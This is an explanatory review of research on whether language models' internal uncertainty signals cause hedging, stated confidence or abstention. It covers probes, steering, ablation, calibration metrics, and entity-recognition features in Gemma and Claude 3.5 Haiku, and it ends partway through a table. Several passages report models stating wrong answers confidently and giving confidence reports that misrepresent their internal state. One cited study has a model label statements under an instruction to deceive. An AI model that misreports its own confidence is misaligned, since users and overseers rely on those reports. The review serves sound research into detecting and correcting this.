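# Whether internal uncertainty signals cause language models to hedge, state low confidence or decline to answer

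## Internal signals, stated uncertainty and what counts as causal evidence

Large language models often state wrong answers as firmly as right ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, who the 27th president of the United States was. It answered Theodore Roosevelt, without hedging, when the correct answer was William Howard Taft. The model had given the tokens (pieces of text) in its reply an average probability of about 0.95.

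A language model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers on the way to an answer. An internal uncertainty signal is anything in those numbers, or in the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, that varies with how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers can often train a simple classifier on the intermediate numbers to predict whether the answer is right, and its predictions are sometimes more accurate than the model's stated confidence.

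An internal signal that predicts errors may not affect what a model says. The model might say "probably" or "I don't know" for another reason, such as phrasing habits learned from its training text. Or the signal might affect the wording, but only weakly or on the wrong scale. We can't tell which is happening from a correlation between hedging and wrong answers alone, and the difference matters to anyone trying to train a model to be less overconfident.

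### How a model computes an answer

A model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately, and both steps add their results to that vector. The vector at a given token after a given layer is the hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because it is a running sum that every later layer uses and adds to. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 2,048 numbers.

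After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state of the final token into a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. Many experiments look at the hidden state at the end of the question because the model hasn't yet written any of the answer, and a single matrix multiplication turns the last layer's state into the scores for the first answer token.

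We can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. For example, positive film reviews might lie further along a direction than negative ones.

### Outward signs of doubt

Hedging means expressing doubt within an answer, with words such as "I think" or "possibly". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two raters sort the answers of five open-weight models into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). Plain declarative sentences counted as qualified. Hedging is hard to score consistently. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.498 on their first pass, where 1 is perfect, and they had to re-read their definitions and score the answers again.

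Stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the number or verbal class a model gives when asked how sure it is. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed models their own earlier answers and had them choose among ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). They converted each choice to the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" became 0.85.

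Abstention means declining to answer because of missing knowledge. It differs from refusing a harmful request, though the phrasing may be similar. Abstentions can be mislabeled as answers. Sadi and colleagues found after scoring that 247 replies that only declined or asked for the missing information had been labeled "correct" or "incorrect", and they relabeled them as abstentions. A model can also assign high probability to the tokens of an abstention. When Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B about the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model replied that no such film existed as of its 2023 knowledge cutoff, with an average token probability of about 0.95.

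### Inward measures of doubt

The cheapest internal measure is answer-token confidence, the probability the model gives its chosen answer. For an answer of several tokens, researchers commonly average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long:

ℓ = (1/n) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier text)

For the Roosevelt answer, ℓ was −0.05, and exp(−0.05) is about 0.95. Raw probabilities may be too high or too low, so researchers usually rescale them to match the model's accuracy. In Kazei's test, the measure was of little use for detecting errors. It averaged about 0.90 per token for right answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

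Semantic entropy takes more computation. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten samples give Roosevelt six times, Taft three times and Wilson once, H is about 0.90. If all ten give Roosevelt, H is zero, although the answer is wrong. Sampling therefore cannot catch mistakes that the model repeats consistently. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses repetition to sort errors. When none of six answers is right, it classes the error as confident if the same wrong answer recurs in at least four of five further samples, and as uncertain if it recurs in at most two.

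A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property, here whether the model's answer is right. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and the weights w and constant b come from training on labelled examples. The vector w is a direction, and the score measures how far along it a hidden state lies.

### Scoring a confidence signal

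*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two properties of a good signal. Sensitivity is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of success.

AUROC measures sensitivity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If a model rates two right answers at 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers at 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. In the data of Sadi and colleagues, hedging in an answer's wording predicted errors only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56.

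Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It rates six at 0.9 confidence and gets three right, a gap of 0.4. It rates the other four at 0.5 and gets two right, a gap of zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a model that gives 0.9 for one right answer and one wrong answer scores 0.41 overall. If it gave 0.5 for both, it would score 0.25.

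None of these measures is enough on its own. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 77.4% of trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. A model with the same accuracy that rated every answer at 0.774 would have a perfect ECE of zero and a respectable Brier score of about 0.175, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its ratings would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

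### Decodable, correlated, sufficient, necessary

People who say that a model "knows" when it is unsure may mean any of four things about an internal uncertainty signal. The signal may be decodable, so that a probe can recover it from the hidden states. It may be correlated with the behaviour, so that the model hedges, gives low ratings or abstains more often when the signal points to error. It may be sufficient to change the behaviour, so that changing the signal alone changes what the model says. Or it may be necessary, so that the behaviour disappears without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, defines sufficiency more strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only the component in question is active. Most experiments on confidence meet the weaker standard, which requires only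 that changing the signal changes the behaviour.

Probing can show only that information about correctness or uncertainty is decodable from a model's hidden states, and even that needs a baseline, because a probe may be recognising hard questions. Kazei's correctness probe on Qwen3-1.7B reached 82.4% accuracy, against 70.0% for always guessing "not correct". But a classifier with no access to the hidden states, using simple features of the question and a label for its expected difficulty, reached 80.0%, and the remaining gap was within the noise. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to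 signals from the output raised AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06, depending on the task, with the smallest gains where the output signals alone already scored close to the maximum.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that early probing researchers largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds. The standard has since become stricter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening in the network.

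Correlation with behaviour is closer to causal evidence but can still mislead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that answer-token confidence and stated confidence each helped to predict abstention in four models, even after controlling for the other. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) proposes that a model's confidence rating and its later decision both reflect a shared internal state, which would make them correlated even if neither influenced the other. It explicitly declines to conclude that a low rating makes a model abstain.

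### Ways to intervene

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

Here v is the direction, and a sets the strength and sign of the change to the hidden state. The usual choice for v is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of one group of examples minus that of another. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average over the 25 answers with the lowest confidence ratings from the average over the 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector does not just separate right answers from wrong ones. If ratings rise when a is positive and fall when it is negative, moving the state along v is sufficient to change the rating.

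Ablation tests necessity by taking something away. To delete a direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

After this, a linear probe with weights w returns the same score for every input. Mean ablation is less selective and replaces a whole hidden state with an average over many examples. Kumaran and colleagues stress that averaging high-confidence and low-confidence states does not yield a state of medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not yield "mediocre". The replacement only removes what was specific to the question.

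Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another to test what it carries. In the corrupt-and-restore version, the researcher corrupts the input, for instance by replacing the answer's tokens with averages, then restores one hidden state from the clean run. Recovery is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). If a confidence rating falls from 0.90 to 0.05 after corruption and returns to 0.50 after the patch, the patch has restored 53% of the lost confidence. In a swap, the donor state comes from a different question. Such a state may disturb the model whatever its confidence level, so Kumaran and colleagues compared swaps between high-confidence and low-confidence answers with swaps between two answers of the same level. A shift towards the donor's level counts as evidence that the state carries confidence only if it exceeds the disturbance in the same-level swaps.

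Attention blocking tests which path information takes to reach the model's confidence rating. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so a researcher can set the attention weights between two tokens to zero over a range of layers without intervening on anything else. If the rating changes, it depended on information that passed between those tokens in those layers.

### An example with two axes

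In a simplified model, the hidden state is just two numbers, h = (x, y). The correctness axis, x, is 2 for every right answer and −2 for every wrong one. The output layer does not use x, and the model hedges whenever y, the wording axis, is below zero. At first, y is 1 for half the right answers and half the wrong ones, and −1 for the rest, so it is unrelated to x.

A probe on x separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The model hedges on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its wording carries no information about correctness. It states a right answer at (2, 1) plainly. Steering along the correctness axis with a = −4 moves that answer to (−2, 1), where a wrong answer would lie, but the model still states it plainly because the output layer does not use the correctness information that the probe reads. Steering the original answer along the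 wording axis with a = −2 moves it to (2, −1), and the model hedges.

Suppose now that the axes are correlated across questions, for example because obscure topics tend to lower both numbers. Of ten right answers, eight lie at (2, 1) and two at (2, −1). Of ten wrong answers, two lie at (−2, 1) and eight at (−2, −1). The model now hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and the correlation between the probe score and plain wording is 0.6. The output layer is unchanged and still does not use x, even though these figures make it look as if the model hedges because of an internal signal that its answer is wrong.

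The correlation also mixes wording into the usual steering vector, which is the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one. These averages lie at (2, 0.6) and (−2, −0.6), so the vector is (4, 1.2). It points mostly along the correctness axis but has a small component along the wording axis.

| Change to the right answer at (2, 1) | New hidden state | Wording |
|---|---|---|
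| Steer along the correctness axis, a = −4 | (−2, 1) | plain |
| Delete the correctness axis | (0, 1) | plain |
| Steer along the wording axis, a = −2 | (2, −1) | hedged |
| Steer along the mean difference, a = −1 | (−2, −0.2) | hedged |
| Delete the mean difference | (−0.11, 0.37) | plain |

A researcher who steered with the mean difference would see hedging appear and might report that the model's internal correctness signal causes its hedging, even though the example is constructed so that it doesn't. Deleting the same vector does not change the wording of any of the twenty answers. Copying a whole hidden state from a hedged wrong answer would mislead in the same way as steering, because it copies y as well as x, but copying x alone would not mislead. The example also gives a simple reason why the direction that best detects a property may not be the one that changes behaviour most, as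 Sadeghi and Becker found in real models.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it labelled factual statements True or False under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. With it, they listed the directions that a truth probe weighs most heavily and, separately, those to which the model's choice is most sensitive. The lists shared only 11% to 14% of their entries. Deleting shared directions flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting directions from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when they ranked the directions on half the statements and tested on the other half, with shared directions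 flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only directions 8.5%. So the directions found only on the probe's list did affect the model's answers, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

Hidden states can also affect a model's output when a probe recovers little from them, so a weak probe result does not show that a state has no causal role. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer states flipped the model's count, although a probe recovered little from those states. It also found late hidden states from which a probe read the count accurately, although patching them had no effect.

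### Two standing cautions

A push can cause behaviour in a way that would never occur without it. In the two-axis example, suppose y always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in ordinary use, so the model never hedges. A push of −2 along the wording axis will make it hedge every time, which shows that the output layer responds to y but does not show why a model hedges without a push. In a real network, the push may also change several properties at once or work through a pathway that normal text does not use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the behaviour.

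One safeguard is to check that the altered states resemble states that occur without intervention. Kumaran and colleagues scaled their vector to 3% of the hidden state's length and multiplied it by 2 or 5. They compared states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way. Most pairs of untouched states at the token in question had similarities between 0.998 and 1.000. With a multiplier of 2, a state's similarity to its original was 0.999, which is inside that range. With a multiplier of 5, it was 0.992 to 0.994, which is outside the range, although the paper describes all its interventions as staying within natural variation. The paper's control is more persuasive. Pushing the hidden state about as far at the next token did not change the rating, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

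The other caution is that an ablation can leave behaviour unchanged even when the model uses the deleted information. If the example had a third number, a copy of y, and the model hedged when either copy was below zero, deleting one copy would change nothing. Barez and colleagues make the general point that duplicates and alternative pathways may preserve the information. Kumaran and colleagues give this as one reason why deleting a single hidden state only partly disrupted confidence ratings. The deletion itself may also be faulty. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges deletions by completeness, whether they remove all of the target property, and selectivity, whether they leave everything else alone. An incomplete deletion can make a signal look unnecessary, and an unselective one can break the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the signal.

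However, backup pathways can be used to explain away any negative result, so that explanation needs its own test, such as deleting the suspected copies of the signal together or blocking attention over many layers at once. If the model's hedges and ratings still don't change, and a probe can no longer recover the signal, there is a fairly strong case that the hedges and ratings do not depend on it.

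## How far stated confidence falls short of what hidden states reveal

### Calculations with a planted error

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models 500 arithmetic word problems generated from templates. Each problem needed two to four steps and was laid out as a conversation in which the model appeared to have answered the earlier steps. In the corrupted versions, they replaced one of those answers with a wrong one, such as 3 + 3 where the problem called for 3 × 3, and recalculated every later step from the wrong value. Other errors added one to a result, multiplied it by ten or gave it in the wrong unit. Because the clean and corrupted versions contain the same problem, a probe can't use problem difficulty to tell them apart.

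The probe was a logistic regression that used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones. At the best layer, its AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.994 across the five setups: two Llama models, Qwen2.5-3B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. When the probe was trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91.

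The models' outputs were much less informative than their hidden states. The best of six measures computed from the token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The four models without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 responses each. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B hedged in about 2% of responses.

One condition also included a request for a confidence score. The paper reports that the scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale and that answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. It concludes that stated confidence is a yes/no judgment of whether the answer looks plausible, not a graded report on the steps behind it. This claim has much less support than the probe result, because the paper gives no AUROC for stated confidence, no figure for how many scores fell at the ends, and no error rates for the two groups. The claim could be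 tested by checking whether answers that are off by one get high confidence and answers that are ten times too large get low confidence.

"Knowing" also overstates what the probe found. The probe was trained to detect whether the context was corrupted, not whether the model's answer was right, and the corrupted and uncorrupted contexts differ in their visible text. A probe on the token vectors at layer 0, before any attention or feed-forward step, already had an AUROC of about 0.91 when the vectors were averaged over the whole prompt. Much of the difference therefore lies in which tokens appear. The comparison is also uneven because the probe's task concerned an earlier step, while the confidence score concerned the final answer. Asking the models whether an earlier step contained a mistake would have been a closer match.

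### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

The same probe could not predict which answers the planted error would spoil. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when a model solved the clean version of a problem but got the corrupted version wrong. Among corrupted problems, the probe's AUROC for failure was between 0.47 and 0.53. This is not very surprising, because training pushed the probe to give every corrupted context the same high score, not to rank them by how much damage the error would do.

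The failure figures are also weak evidence. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few correct answers that an error could make wrong. And the paper's formula counts a problem as a non-failure if the model gets both versions wrong. A result near 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether the probe could predict wrong answers in general.

The models also redid the corrupted step. The share of corrupted problems that the probe flagged then fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. The paper rightly claims "decodability, not causation" for its signal. Redoing a step changes the text as well as the hidden states, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the probe's direction.

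Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, found a similar gap between hidden states and confidence in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole sequence over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They swapped characters in maths questions to imitate typing errors. A probe on the hidden states of LLaDA 8B separated clean questions from noisy ones with a score above 0.99. The noise cut accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but the model's average token confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. This noise probe ranked answers hardly better than chance, because it detects a property of the question, which stays the same whichever answer the model gives. A different probe, trained on the hidden states of the answer to predict correctness, reached an AUROC of 0.665, a modest improvement on the 0.575 for token confidence.

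### Hedging that nobody asked for

Most users never ask for a confidence score and see only the wording of the answer. Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with the main referent removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They measured the wording and correctness of the answers but did not examine hidden states. Their study can therefore show how little the wording reveals, but not whether the hidden states contained a better signal.

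The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, with rates from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. This count includes answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely", and only 2.1% of wrong answers were outright assertive. Hedging did give some indication of error, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

That difference looks substantial beside the AUROC of only 0.56, but the models hedged too rarely for it to help much. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. For a yes/no signal, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two rates:

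0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 ≈ 0.57

The three-level coding of the wording gives nearly the same figure. Even when a question didn't say what it referred to and the model had to guess, only 27.3% of wrong answers included a hedge, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to questions asked in full. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Where the comparison came from

Early work was more optimistic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. In one method, the model proposes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence score, called P(True). In another method, they added an extra output and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict from the question alone whether the model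 would answer correctly. This output had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, but it transferred unevenly. On a story-completion task, it scored 0.606 after training on trivia alone and 0.853 once the training included that task. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the trained output.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, dropped correctness from the comparison and asked whether a model's wording matches its own consistency. For an answer that makes one claim, their score is

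faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Here confidence is the share of 20 fresh answers that do not contradict the original, and decisiveness is how likely the claim sounds from the wording alone. If the model states an answer flatly and 12 of the 20 are compatible with it, faithfulness is 0.6. Scores are then averaged over levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models tested scored 0.52 to 0.57. Instructions to hedge when unsure raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, but the hedges were often misplaced. *MetaFaith* (2025) added a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness to check whether less consistent answers at least sound less certain.

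Later researchers compared the model's words with a probe on frozen hidden states, which neither of these projects had done. This changed the claim from "the wording doesn't match the model's consistency" to "the model contains better information than it expresses". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model as having hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any score computed from its output probabilities. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models.

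One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer, "BMW", a probability of 0.761. The two right and four wrong candidate answers form eight right-wrong pairs. Answer probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. Over all questions, the probe beat the best output score by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The main comparison leaves out confidence scores that the models stated in words because they did poorly in early trials.

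### The probe has seen the answers

All of these comparisons between probes and statements share a flaw. Researchers train the probe on hundreds or thousands of examples labelled right or wrong, but the model states its confidence without any such training. Some of the gap in AUROC therefore comes from this difference in supervision.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that their probes answered questions more accurately than the models did when asked directly. They then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT2-XL, on correct answers, which gave it the same access to labels as the probe. This reversed the result on two of the three datasets. The fine-tuned model beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and by 4.0 on a set of factual claims, but lost by 1.7 on yes/no search queries.

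Later papers often skip this step. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on about 1,080 labelled examples per domain and found them better calibrated than stated confidence in all three domains. It took this to suggest that hidden states encode confidence information that the models do not fully express. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence is near chance, and calls the problem a "readout failure". That may be right, but a trained probe will outperform untrained stated confidence even when nothing has failed, because the model has not been taught which number to give.

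The objection has limits, since labels can't put information into a frozen hidden state. If a probe ranks new answers well, the state contains something that predicts correctness, even if that is only the difficulty of the question. But the objection does remove the suggestion that the model has a finished estimate and doesn't report it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fits this reading. The paper used a probe to score a model's own answers, then fine-tuned the model to state those scores as its confidence. The model then stated well-calibrated confidence without the probe. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model caught wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

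Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, make a more even comparison in the Qwen2.5 family. They trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, rather than whether they were correct, and then rescaled both the probe scores and the stated confidence. On 842 matched questions, the probe still had a better Brier score than stated confidence, 0.152 against 0.171. Agreement among ten sampled answers did better than both, at 0.147.

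The same study found that different measures of stated confidence barely agree. Models expressed their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass when a wrong answer lost points. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those same questions when given the choice. The size of any gap between stated confidence and what hidden states reveal therefore depends on how the researcher asks for confidence.

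### Wrong order or wrong scale

Stated confidence can fall short of a probe in two ways. In a ranking gap, the ratings put answers in a worse order. In a level gap, the order is as good but the numbers are too high or too low. Here are five invented answers, with ratings from two invented models:

| Answer | Outcome | Probe | Model with a level gap | Model with a ranking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
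| A | right | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B | right | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| C | right | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| D | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| E | wrong | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The two models have the same Brier score for different reasons. The model with the level gap ranks the answers exactly as the probe does, so a simple conversion of its stated confidence (0.99 becomes 0.90, and so on) would lower its Brier score to the probe's 0.14. The model with the ranking gap has the right average confidence but ranks the answers no better than chance, so no conversion that keeps its ranking can lower its score below 0.20.

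In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. Its stated confidence separated forecasts that came true from those that didn't about as well as a probe of its hidden states did, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. But stated confidence was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.093 against the probe's 0.044. Forecasts that the model rated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time. In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691 and a calibration error of 0.102 against 0.255.

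The diffusion models have the opposite problem. Yadav and colleagues report that rescaling cut LLaDA's calibration error on noisy questions from 0.610 to 0.133 but left its AUROC at 0.575, where 0.5 is chance.

Rescaling a model's output signals uses labels, as training a probe does, so it gives those signals some of the supervision the probe has had. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), four output-based signals had Brier scores of 0.222 to 0.663 before rescaling and 0.187 to 0.198 after it. The best probe scored 0.184, so most of the apparent advantage of hidden states came from differences in scale. To show that hidden states hold information missing from a model's ratings, researchers should therefore report AUROC, or compare Brier scores only after rescaling both the probe's scores and the model's ratings.

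### What a gap leaves open about causation

If the comparison is fair and the probe still ranks answers better, the ratings leave out some of the information about correctness that the hidden states contain, but they may still depend on the rest. A level gap is even weaker evidence that the ratings are disconnected from the internal signal, because the first model in the table could be computing its ratings from the probe's signal alone.

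The absence of a gap also does not show that stated confidence depends on the internal signal. Eternis-Forecaster's ratings rank forecasts as well as the probe does, but the two could both reflect a third property, such as whether the news articles in the prompt contained the answer. Sarfati and colleagues report that the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Ratings that reflected this difference would rank the forecasts well even if they did not depend on the direction that the probe found.

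There may not be a single internal signal for the ratings to match. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that in Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state just before the answer predicts both stated confidence and answer-token confidence, each well beyond what the other explains. A rating could closely follow one signal in the hidden state and look unrelated to another.

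The token positions where a probe succeeds are also a poor guide to where the confidence rating comes from. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and the upcoming rating from positions where steering and patching had no effect on the rating.

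## Features for familiar names and the default to decline

The first strong causal evidence about abstention came from questions about unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Shifting the chat model's activations along these directions could make it decline questions about famous people or invent facts about unfamiliar people.

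### Finding the features

They found the directions with sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The first half of the autoencoder computes the activations a₁, a₂ and so on from x. The second half holds the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector b. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the number of activations above zero, so only a few directions contribute at any one token. Many of the directions then respond to something a person can recognise. A direction together with its activation is a feature, and raising a feature's activation by hand is the same as steering along its direction. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder trains without labels, which researchers use only afterwards to choose among the features.

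Ferrando and colleagues took the names of about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the base model, the version before chat training, complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

They then scored each feature by how often it was active on the last token of known names minus how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. For features of unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find general features, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four types of name. For example, a feature that scored 0.50 for every type would rank above one that scored 0.85 for players but 0.20 for songs. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the known-name feature was active on "Michael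 Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The features are far from perfect detectors. On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-name feature of Gemma 2 2B was active on 53% and the known-name feature on 6%. Many of these titles, which the model could hardly have seen, therefore activated neither feature. The features might instead track how surprising tokens are, since unfamiliar names may contain less predictable ones. On ordinary web text, however, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the probability of the token, although the unknown-name feature did tend to be active on less predictable tokens.

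### Steering towards declining and towards invention

The steering tests used the chat model, which Google had fine-tuned partly on examples that encourage it to decline. Without steering, the model declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B raised the share it declined to almost 100% for every type of name. Adding the known-name feature lowered the share only slightly, though it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player it normally declined to discuss.

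They also tested necessity. For a unit direction d, they changed every weight matrix W that writes to the hidden state:

W′ = W − W dᵀd

After this change, no component can write anything along d. With the unknown-name direction removed this way, the model declined far less often.

The pushes were around twice the length of the hidden state, while Kumaran and colleagues used pushes of 6% to 15% of that length in their work on confidence ratings. In one example, the unsteered model was asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born and answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used for the main test, it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 its text began to break down.

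Steering also changed how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) carry facts, such as "Clippers" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard, from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for famous players, while steering with the known-name feature increased it.

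Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random features at the same strength. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and significantly more than seven of them did in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than all ten did in Llama, nine did in Gemma 2 2B, and only one did in Gemma 2 9B.

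This makes the steering result a little ambiguous. The unknown-name feature might trigger a decline directly, or it might prevent the model from retrieving the facts it needs to answer, which would then lead it to decline. The feature would cause abstention in either case, but only in the first would it be a signal that the model uses to decide whether to answer.

The results carried over only partly to Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline more often, and deleting that feature's direction made it decline less often, but adding the known-name feature did not make it decline less. The features also had only a slight effect when the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name. Without steering, Gemma leaned towards "Yes" even for names it did not know.

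### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which map how features raise or lower one another as the model produces a single output token. They then tested the map by turning features up or down.

One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers had the model continue a sentence about him outside the chat format, it answered pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The graph showed features for sports pushing towards the name of a sport, while a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" pushed more strongly towards an apology. Features that are active on any chat prompt feed this group, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar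 names strengthen that tendency.

For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default unless these features suppress that response, so it doesn't need to detect ignorance to decline.

| Question | Usual response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | raise known-answer features | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
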